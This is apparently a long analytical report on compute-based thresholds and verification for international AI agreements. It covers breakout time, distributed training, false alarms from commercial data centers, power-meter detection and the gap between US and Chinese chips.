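| Trigger | What it tracks | Warning | How a rival observes it | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Work on one model | Days to months | Inspections, spies or leaks | Missed project |
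| Cluster | Capacity at one site | One to two years of construction | Satellites, permits, power supply | False alarm over a commercial site, or a run divided among sites |
| Compute stock | Capacity of a whole country | Years of purchases | Production, sales and customs records | False alarm |

### How much warning each one gives

A limit on training runs tracks the danger most closely, because it measures the compute used to train a particular model. But a run may be over before anyone abroad learns of it. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size a month, or one every 32 hours. Leading runs still take months because developers keep making them larger.

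A government gets more warning of a cluster because somebody has to build it. Epoch AI recorded no working chips at Colossus 2 in February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents that October, 560,000 in April 2026 and about 1.1 million from July 2026. A government with a threshold of 500,000 would have had about thirteen months' warning from the first record, but less than six if it had waited for the first chips to start working. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, capacity went from nothing in late January 2026 to 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April, so nearly all the warning came from the construction.

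A state can't see improvements in the chips by watching construction. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Each year, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold, and speed per watt rose by about a third. An owner can therefore make a site faster by replacing its chips with newer ones, without a new building or a larger power supply.

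A country's stock can't grow that suddenly, because making and installing chips takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were working if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Sales records therefore show even the newest chips a few months before they start working. But the world's stock tripled in 2025, and a country whose stock grew at that rate would pass a threshold of twice its present stock in less than eight months.

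A country's stock of chips also limits the size of any training run. One million H100-equivalents working for a year at 50% utilization complete about 3×10<sup>28</sup> operations, and their owner can't exceed that by hiding the chips or dividing them among buildings. But the size of the stock doesn't show how its owner intends to use it. Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

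### Training one model at several sites

A limit on single clusters makes sense if a large run needs all its chips in one place, but this is becoming less true. The simplest way to divide a run among sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of data. The sites then exchange the adjustments they calculated, average them, and apply the result, so they start the next batch with identical copies. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several neighboring buildings. Nvidia has tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

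Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 processors in one building, but used more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, report that Meta has kept its processors busy in runs across several buildings, and that only 11.3% of the network traffic went between buildings. Meta now wants to link regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart, where connections carry less data and signals take longer to arrive. In tests and simulations, reorganizing the work made training up to 65% faster than it was with Meta's existing setup, so a badly organized long-distance run could waste a lot of time.

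Few places can supply a gigawatt or more to one site, so companies have ordinary reasons to split a training run across several. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater data centers as a network of sites that work on one job. Splitting a run is therefore not in itself a sign of evasion.

Large runs like Meta's rely on fast links. A method called DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth because each site trains alone for a number of steps between exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from Google that also doesn't wait for slow or broken sites. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived. On a model with 5 billion parameters, the method used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and scored 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for conventional training.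 In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, it kept the system doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training.

Two of the experiments matter for a state that wants to train a model on whatever chips it has. In one, Douillard and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of Google chip at once with little or no loss of quality. In the other, they added and removed chips partway through a run to imitate computing that is free at night. Starting with four groups of chips and sometimes using sixteen, they finished in 62% of the original time. A state might similarly train in its civilian data centers during quiet hours, without ever setting aside a whole site.

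Published runs of this kind are still small. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. A 5-billion-parameter model processed a trillion tokens, which took about 3×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or one thirty-thousandth of 10<sup>27</sup>. It is uncertain how efficiently the method would train a frontier model over such slow links.

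If distributed training works at large scale, it will make a limit on single clusters much easier to evade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Twenty such sites, with 100,000 H100s in total, would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 116 days at 50% utilization. Each site would draw about 7 megawatts, below the estimated detection floor of 10, even though H100s use more power than newer chips for the same work. Links between sites like Google DeepMind's would also stay under the 25-gigabit limit in MIRI's draft agreement, so inspectors or informers would have to show that the sites were working on the same job.

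A limit on the national stock avoids this weakness because the twenty sites still need 100,000 chips in total. If slow links leave those chips idle some of the time, the state needs more chips or a longer run. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers partly for this reason. They also suggest restricting how much data can leave each small group of chips, so that the group can run a model for users but can't usefully contribute to a training run. Inspectors would probably have to make that restriction much tighter to stop a method that needs only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

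### Breakout time

A state can stay within a limit on its stock and still move chips quickly from civilian work to a dangerous project. Nuclear analysts have a measure for a similar problem. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, usually taken as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). For AI, it could mean the time a state needs to complete a run of a given size with the chips it already has:

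breakout time = FLOP required ÷ (chips redirected × FLOP per chip per day)

Suppose a state has one million H100-equivalents running chatbots, search engines and other civilian services, and it redirects half of them to one training run. At 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, each chip completes 8.64×10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so 500,000 chips complete 4.32×10<sup>25</sup> operations a day.

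10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (4.32×10<sup>25</sup>) ≈ 23 days

10<sup>28</sup> ÷ (4.32×10<sup>25</sup>) ≈ 231 days

Both times would double if utilization were only 25%, or if the state trained in 16-bit arithmetic. The state would also need time beforehand to connect the chips and prepare its data and software. The example is close to the position of China, whose recorded stock was 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

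Before Iran accepted limits in 2013, its breakout time was two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal raised this to about twelve months, mainly by limiting Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and 300 kilograms of lightly enriched uranium gas. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began to exceed the limits. By June 2020 estimates had fallen to three to six months, and by November 2024 to a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

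A treaty would have to limit a state to about 63,000 H100-equivalents to give twelve months' warning of a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run, assuming the state could redirect half its chips. For a 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP run, the limit would be about 630,000. The five largest American owners held 14.3 million at the end of 2025. Half of those could in principle complete the larger run in 16 days, though that is far more chips than any known run has used. To reach even the higher limit, the United States would have to give up more than 95% of those companies' chips, whereas Iran roughly halved its working centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal.

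The comparison with uranium also makes AI look easier to manage than it is. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, whereas analysts know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. Former American officials thought Iran would need about another year to turn the uranium into a weapon, and the Arms Control Association doubts that one untested bomb would be of much use. A developer, however, can run many copies of a finished model on the chips that trained it. Post-training and testing would take some time, but a government that counted on a long delay after the training run could be badly mistaken.

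*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out another difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the other half, whereas AI models help researchers build better ones. The post therefore recommends an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the true figure would still be at least one year if the estimate were too optimistic. It uses the time needed to reach dangerous abilities as its measure, instead of a FLOP total, and proposes that governments destroy some of the strongest existing models to lengthen that time. This measure addresses the danger more directly, but it depends on a forecast of research progress, and two rival governments are unlikely to agree on one.

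Breakout time measures capacity and is weak evidence of intent. Iran's fell sharply between May 2019 and June 2020, yet the State Department concluded in 2020 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build one, it would more likely use secret facilities, a route that the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls "sneak-out." The AI equivalent would be a training run on smuggled or unrecorded chips, which a calculation based on the declared stock would miss.

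Inspectors could connect a country's stock of chips to its training runs by accounting for how the chips are used. Under one scheme that Scher and Thiergart discuss, each data center keeps a register of its work, and inspectors repeat some of the computations to check it. The state then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At 50% utilization, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP takes about 11.6 million H100-days, or 3% of what a million H100s provide in a year. To rule out such a run on a stock of that size, inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the year's chip-hours. For a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, they would have to account for a little over two-thirds.

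### How developers divide their compute

The assumption that a state could redirect half its chips is close to what a leading company could do without cutting off its customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to figures Epoch AI collected from press reports. Either company could have put about half its compute into one run and kept serving its customers, but its other research would have stopped.

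Most research computing doesn't go into the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what OpenAI and two Chinese companies spent on all research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
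| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their total spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs, and one family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's figure. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

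If OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2025, as they had in 2024, they took about a twentieth of all its compute. The company could then have given a final run up to twenty times as much chip time without buying any more chips. A threshold based on the size of past runs would therefore greatly underestimate how large a run the company could do.

The same figures imply a slower breakout for a state that still has to do the experiments. Spending on compute largely reflects how long a company uses the chips. If a 23-day final run were between 10% and 23% of the whole effort, the project would occupy 500,000 chips for roughly 100 to 240 days. That is probably an overestimate for a single model, because some of a company's research is for later models. A state that trails the leaders might also skip some experiments by learning from their results. MiniMax's high share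 for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

A state could also finish its experiments in advance, keeping each one below the limit on training runs. Uranium enrichment is a close parallel, because reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. This is why Iran's stockpile of 20% uranium had such a large effect on its breakout time. Iran diluted or converted that stockpile under the interim deal of 2013, but a state can't undo what its researchers have learned. A limit that applied only to the final run would therefore take effect after most of the work was done.

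Companies already routinely move chips between these uses. Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network between the Fairwater sites that lets the company shift pretraining, reinforcement learning and other work among them. A company with such a network could begin a breakout by changing its schedule, with no construction or chip deliveries for a foreign government to notice.

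## Commercial data centers and false alarms

Companies build most of the world's large data centers to develop AI models and sell access to them. Most sites that cross a size threshold will therefore do so because of business growth, and a government that uses such a threshold as a trigger has to decide how to respond to them.

### How quickly ordinary sites cross a threshold

The record for computing speed at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If both trends continued, some company would cross even a threshold set at ten times today's record in about two years for computing speed and less than three for power. Companies' plans imply somewhat slower growth in computing speed. Epoch AI expects the record to rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents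 in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months.

Suppose that at the end of 2025 a government had set a threshold of 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little above the record of about 470,000. Four sites, owned by Amazon, Meta, Oracle and SpaceXAI, would have passed it by the end of May 2026. All four had been running at a smaller size in 2025, and their owners had kept adding chips.

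In early November 2026, the data centers with the most IT power were New Carlisle (about 1,037 megawatts), Colossus 2 (about 946) and Abilene (about 824). According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), five American sites should exceed 1,500 megawatts by the end of 2028 if their owners keep to their plans. The largest would be Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts.

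If a state adopted one of the limits in draft treaties as a deterrence trigger, dozens of existing data centers would already exceed it. On June 11, 2026, Epoch AI's data showed 39 data centers in operation, the smallest with about 32,000 H100-equivalents. All 39 were above the 5,000 at which *A Narrow Path* would ban a cluster, and 34 were above the 50,000 at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would begin closer scrutiny. Twenty-five had more than 100,000, enough to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within 120 days. Two of the proposed bans set that amount as their limit. The true numbers are higher, since the database probably covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

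### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 100 large sites exceed a threshold and that the only two dangerous projects are among them. The trigger would flag both projects, but 98 of its 100 alarms would be false. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms, but it reduces the share that are false only if dangerous projects are more common at the largest sites. If they are equally common at sites of every size and only ten of the 100 sites exceed the threshold, 98% of alarms would still be false on average, and the threshold would miss both projects about four times in five. Commercial growth would raise the share of false alarms to 99% if companies built another 100 large sites and the number of dangerous projects stayed at two.

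Further tests can rule out most of the false alarms. Suppose a second test flags both dangerous sites and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves two dangerous sites and about five harmless ones. A third test, equally accurate and independent of the second, would leave the two dangerous sites and an average of 0.25 harmless ones. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, since an unusual but innocent computing job could trigger several of them at once.

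A frightened government might strike without waiting for the other tests. If its only choices were to strike or do nothing, a 2% chance that a site was dangerous would justify a strike when failing to stop a dangerous project was more than 49 times as bad as hitting a harmless site (0.98 ÷ 0.02). Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers explains why leaders might think the difference was that large. They could see a missed project as the start of their rival's permanent dominance, and if each side expects the other to think this way, both have a motive to attack first. So a government could know that nearly all its alarms were false and still act on one. The calculation changes if the government can first find out more without losing much.

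Whether an alarm is false also depends on the policy. Under MAIM, a company training its next flagship model is usually harmless, so an alarm about it would usually be false, but MIRI would regard many of the same alarms as correct.

### One building, several uses

Epoch AI notes that a site can run many workloads at once or be divided among users. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic, a competitor, uses it. Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

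Instruments can detect the difference between training and inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, exchange their results and start again, about once a second. Inference handles separate requests that arrive at irregular times. Research agents, AI systems that write code and run experiments to improve AI, are harder to recognize because they mostly use a finished model to generate text, which uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers does. This gap is serious because fully automated AI research is the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want states to deter.

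Several kinds of evidence could narrow down what a site is doing:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's declaration | The claimed use of the chips | Whether the claim is true |
| Inspection visit | The number and type of chips and how they are connected | What the chips do when inspectors are away |
| Power measurements | Whether a large training run is probably under way | Whether the run is permitted, and what any inference is for |
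| Network measurements | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Activity on chips outside the monitored network |
| Rerun workloads | Whether declared work produces the declared results | Work that the operator did not declare |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that no undeclared work is taking place. For the first check, inspectors would rerun a random sample of declared jobs. If 5% of a site's declared jobs were false, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To find undeclared work, inspectors would compare the computing that the declared jobs needed with the site's total, which they could estimate from its power use.

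Reruns could also help distinguish research agents from customer service, because they require the instructions the model received. But those instructions include customers' private data and developers' secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes rerunning the jobs in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, but concedes that building one would be difficult. It suggests that more physical access could make up for some of the missing technology in the meantime. For example, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

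Baker and colleagues also propose staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Neither needs new technology, and an engineer may know what a group of agents is for. The value of both depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further.

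### What a power meter can detect

Power measurements are attractive because they don't require trusting the operator. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could pick out the regular rhythm of a training run. The rhythm drifts as equipment slows down or recovers, so the method follows a moving frequency. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings and wrongly flagged 1% of recordings in which inference had replaced the main training run. The method needs at least two readings a second.

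A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% error rate means about three false alarms a day at each site that follows the rules. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by combining recordings over time, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. Training could be hidden from the meter, but the most effective disguise they tested failed in 87% of simulated day-long runs and, in small experiments, nearly doubled the compute that training needed.

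A real site could produce more false alarms than the simulated ones, because the meter detects a regular rhythm and training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent causes, including bulk testing of finished models and groups of servers that only read customers' prompts. They also found that power management on one Nvidia A100 chip produced a cycle every two to three seconds. A government could learn to recognize such patterns only if it had access to each site. Even a correct detection would often be of a legal training run, since commercial developers train models all the time.

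A more intrusive method checks whether the current a chip draws matches the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a small language model. Software learned the current patterns of these permitted activities and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

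At that rate, a site with 100,000 independently monitored chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a working system would have to combine the signals. The method also depends on a clean reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But when training contaminated the reference, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm during later training.

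Both experiments concern the type of work, but a FLOP limit also requires an estimate of the amount of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper bound on the hidden computation consistent with a given record of power use. An inspector could use such a bound to rule out a large hidden run without knowing what the remaining computation was for.

### The circularity objection

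Collecting most of this evidence requires access to the site, which again raises the circular problem that Abecassis described in MIRI's essay on MAIM. States would need inspections to make their threats credible, but they would need those threats to get the inspections.

Abecassis describes one solution, though he has reservations about it. A state could threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centers, until its rival admitted inspectors. He knows of no precedent for this and thinks states would have good reason to resist what he calls blackmail. He would also want to examine any access obtained this way very carefully. A size-based trigger backed by a threat of attack comes close to this solution, because nearly all the buildings under threat are harmless.

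Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with what states can already do alone and develop into international verification later. Intelligence agencies don't need a treaty to spy on a rival's laboratories, and security at most laboratories is poor. States won't hurry to accept verification without a strong reason, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the pressure of deterrence would provide one. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

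This answers the logical objection, as long as spies can learn enough to support the first threats. They may well learn enough at a commercial laboratory with careless security. A secret state project would be harder to spy on, and it is also the kind of project a government would most need to be right about.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a rival hardened its projects against attack and kept refusing transparency as the pressure rose, other states would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. But a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence if operators of harmless sites usually refuse too. In the illustrative example, suppose the operators of both dangerous sites and 90% of the harmless ones refuse inspection. Of about 90 refusals, 88 would come from harmless sites. An agreement could make refusals more informative, because a state that had promised access would have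 less excuse for withholding it. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already treat such a refusal as a sign of something worse.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that no technical expert had derived either number. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests,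 the kind that required inspections.

Like the earthquakes, commercial data centers are common, harmless and hard to tell from the thing that worries the other side. If inspectors visited three of the 100 sites in the example, chosen at random, they would have a 6% chance of reaching at least one of the two dangerous projects. Seven visits would raise this to 14%. Neither figure would reassure a nervous government, so inspectors would need other evidence to choose where to go. The possibility of a visit might still discourage a violation, but how much discouragement is enough is again a political question.

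Opponents of the test ban could also exploit real technical doubts. A country might have muffled an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, although nobody knew how practical this would be. Critics of the ban emphasized the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasized its difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects the same kind of dispute over compute thresholds, with some objections exposing real weaknesses and others coming from people who want no agreement.

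Data centers are harder to inspect than earthquake sites in one respect, because they hold many secrets. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who checks its chips and network traffic could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing and where the bottlenecks are. The inspected state fears this, so it restricts access. The restrictions leave more doubt, which leads politicians in the other state to demand stricter verification, and the stricter methods expose even more.

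Daley mainly proposes designing the instruments to report only whether a site is complying, and letting the inspected state check what they have recorded. He also wants both sides to test such systems together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries did this with systems for monitoring nuclear tests, but it took them two decades, and an agreement on AI would need results much sooner.

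### Sites in third countries

DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is the fifth-largest AI data center by power, at 473 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Epoch lists no user for the site, and Pilz and colleagues caution that a supercomputer's location doesn't establish who uses it.

Even when the users are known, it can be unclear which country a site should count against. The Emirati company G42 owns Stargate UAE, which is meant for OpenAI. Epoch AI expects it to have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and two million by the start of 2028. In New York State, G42 and Anthropic are users of the Lake Mariner data center, which belongs to the cloud company Fluidstack. If a treaty assigned sites by location, Stargate UAE would count as Emirati and Lake Mariner as American. Assigning them by user would instead make Stargate UAE American and Lake Mariner partly Emirati.

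American companies have announced several more projects in the Gulf. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* reported in spring 2026 that all of them, including a 500-megawatt xAI data center in Saudi Arabia, were still under construction. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* says the United States and the Gulf states increasingly depend on each other, because the United States needs the Gulf in order to expand its own computing quickly and the Gulf states need American technology. A threat against one of these sites would therefore involve the host country as well as the United States.

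Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in March 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports three damaged facilities, while Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, reports two data centers. According to Iranian state media, the Revolutionary Guards chose the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran justified that strike by the site's alleged use and made no claim about its size. Soliman thinks the strikes were also meant to create hesitation about the Emirates' plans for AI. A state with a similar aim could use a size-based trigger as its excuse for an attack.

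A host country can make a peaceful inquiry easier. Brookings warns that foreign governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. These powers are a security risk for the United States, but they also mean that a worried rival could ask the host about a data center. China might find it easier to get an answer from the United Arab Emirates than from the United States, particularly if the Emirates wanted good relations with both.

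### Asking before striking

Most sites that cross a size threshold will be harmless, so crossing it justifies asking questions but not striking. The answers can provide the second and third pieces of evidence needed in the base-rate example. The operator could declare what the site is for and allow a power meter at its grid connection, and inspectors could then look more closely at anything that didn't match the declaration. A government considering force would need evidence of what the site was doing, such as a large undeclared training run or a credible report from someone who worked there.

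A rival could use the inquiry to gain time. Daley warns that a system which detects a forbidden run only after the developers have trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." The questions should therefore begin during construction, before the site can train anything, with answers due before the chips start working. This wouldn't help against a rival that converted an operating site, so existing sites would need continuous monitoring.

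The burden of answering would also be very uneven. Of the 39 sites operating in June 2026, 35 were in the United States and one was in China, although the database covers American sites more thoroughly. The United States could hardly expect China to open Horinger to inspectors if American companies refused to explain their own much larger sites.

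## Unequal chips and the fairness of equal limits

Even if the United States and China agreed to open their data centers to inspectors, they would still have to agree on a limit. An equal limit on chips or power would allow the United States more computing, because the Nvidia chips in the largest American sites do more arithmetic per watt, and much more per chip, than the chips Huawei makes. Each government therefore has reasons to prefer a different unit.

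### Compute per megawatt

Dividing a site's H100-equivalents by its IT power shows how much computing speed its owner gets from each megawatt. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. For SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts in August 2026.

Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt

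Colossus 2: 1,112,000 ÷ 946 ≈ 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt

Rounded to two significant figures, these are 480 and 1,200. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing speed but uses less than six times the power, so it gets about 2.5 times as much speed from each megawatt.

| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,200 |
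| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

Computing speed per megawatt depends more on the type of chip than on the country. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site with almost the same power as Horinger but only 40% of its computing speed. It appears to use the H20, a chip that Nvidia made slower to comply with American export rules. American sites differ too, and New Carlisle gets only about 790 per megawatt.

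The ratio for Horinger is quite uncertain. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. They infer this mix from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start working four months after a customer buys them. Their 90% confidence interval for the site's computing speed is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 210 to 830 per megawatt if the power estimate is right. Even 830 per megawatt is well below the ratio for Colossus 2.

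These figures understate the gap for training in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. The 910C has no built-in support for it, so Epoch AI rates the chip by comparing its 16-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed. In 8-bit training, Nvidia's chips can run at full speed, but the 910C still has to run in 16-bit, at about half the speed its rating implies. Colossus 2 would then get about five times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger.

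### Three equal limits

Suppose both countries accept the same limit on any single site. The table compares a site full of Huawei 910Cs, each worth 0.76 H100-equivalents, with one full of Nvidia B200s or B300s, each worth about 2.5. It uses the rates per megawatt at Horinger and Colossus 2, and the last two columns show how much of its computing each of these would have to give up.

| Limit per site | Huawei site | Nvidia site | Cut at Horinger | Cut at Colossus 2 |
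|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 48,000 H100-equivalents | 118,000 H100-equivalents | 41% | 89% |
| 100,000 chips | 76,000 H100-equivalents | 250,000 H100-equivalents | 12% | 77% |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 132,000 chips, 210 MW | 40,000 chips, 85 MW | None | 91% |

The United States does best under a limit on chips, which would leave an American site with more than three times the computing speed of a Chinese one. A limit on power would leave the American site with 2.5 times the speed. Only a limit in H100-equivalents makes the two sites equal on paper, and it requires the largest cut at Colossus 2 and none at Horinger.

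A Chinese site would need about 2.5 times as much electricity to reach the limit in H100-equivalents, but electricity is China's most plentiful input. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the AI gap. A limit on megawatts would cap the one input in which China is ahead. Getting the extra chips the site would need is a bigger problem, since Huawei can make only a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

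### Manufacturing, memory and software

Chipmakers fit more arithmetic units onto a piece of silicon by printing smaller transistors, which also generally use less energy. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter with its best process in mass production. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation of chips. American export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines it would need to catch up, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold advantage to last through 2030.

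Huawei can compensate by using more silicon per chip, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's chips made with a similar process. This is probably why Huawei made the two main pieces of silicon in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, about 40% smaller than those in the 910C, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 has only half the rated performance of an H100.

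Memory affects how much of a chip's speed a developer can use, because the arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly. The 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, moves 4 terabytes a second, half as much as a B300. But it does only about a fifth as much 8-bit arithmetic, so it has more memory speed per H100-equivalent than the B300. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions against judging chips by operations per second alone. Producing each piece of an answer requires reading a model's parameters from memory, so a Chinese site held to the same limit in H100-equivalents might serve users better than its rating suggests.

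American developers have had better software. Developers have had far longer to refine CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. If a Chinese developer achieved 25% utilization and an American one 50%, the Chinese developer would need twice as long for the same run under an equal limit in H100-equivalents.

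That disadvantage may be shrinking. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, published after DeepSeek had released versions of six of its programming tools for Huawei's chips, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed." They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. But Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind. A foreign government would have trouble telling which view is right, because better software makes a cluster more useful without changing its chips or power supply.

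### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei also compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. The CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical links that let every chip communicate quickly with every other. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* uses figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis to compare the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which fits 72 processors into one rack.

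| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 3.0×10<sup>17</sup> | 1.8×10<sup>17</sup> |
| Power for the whole system | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Memory speed | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |

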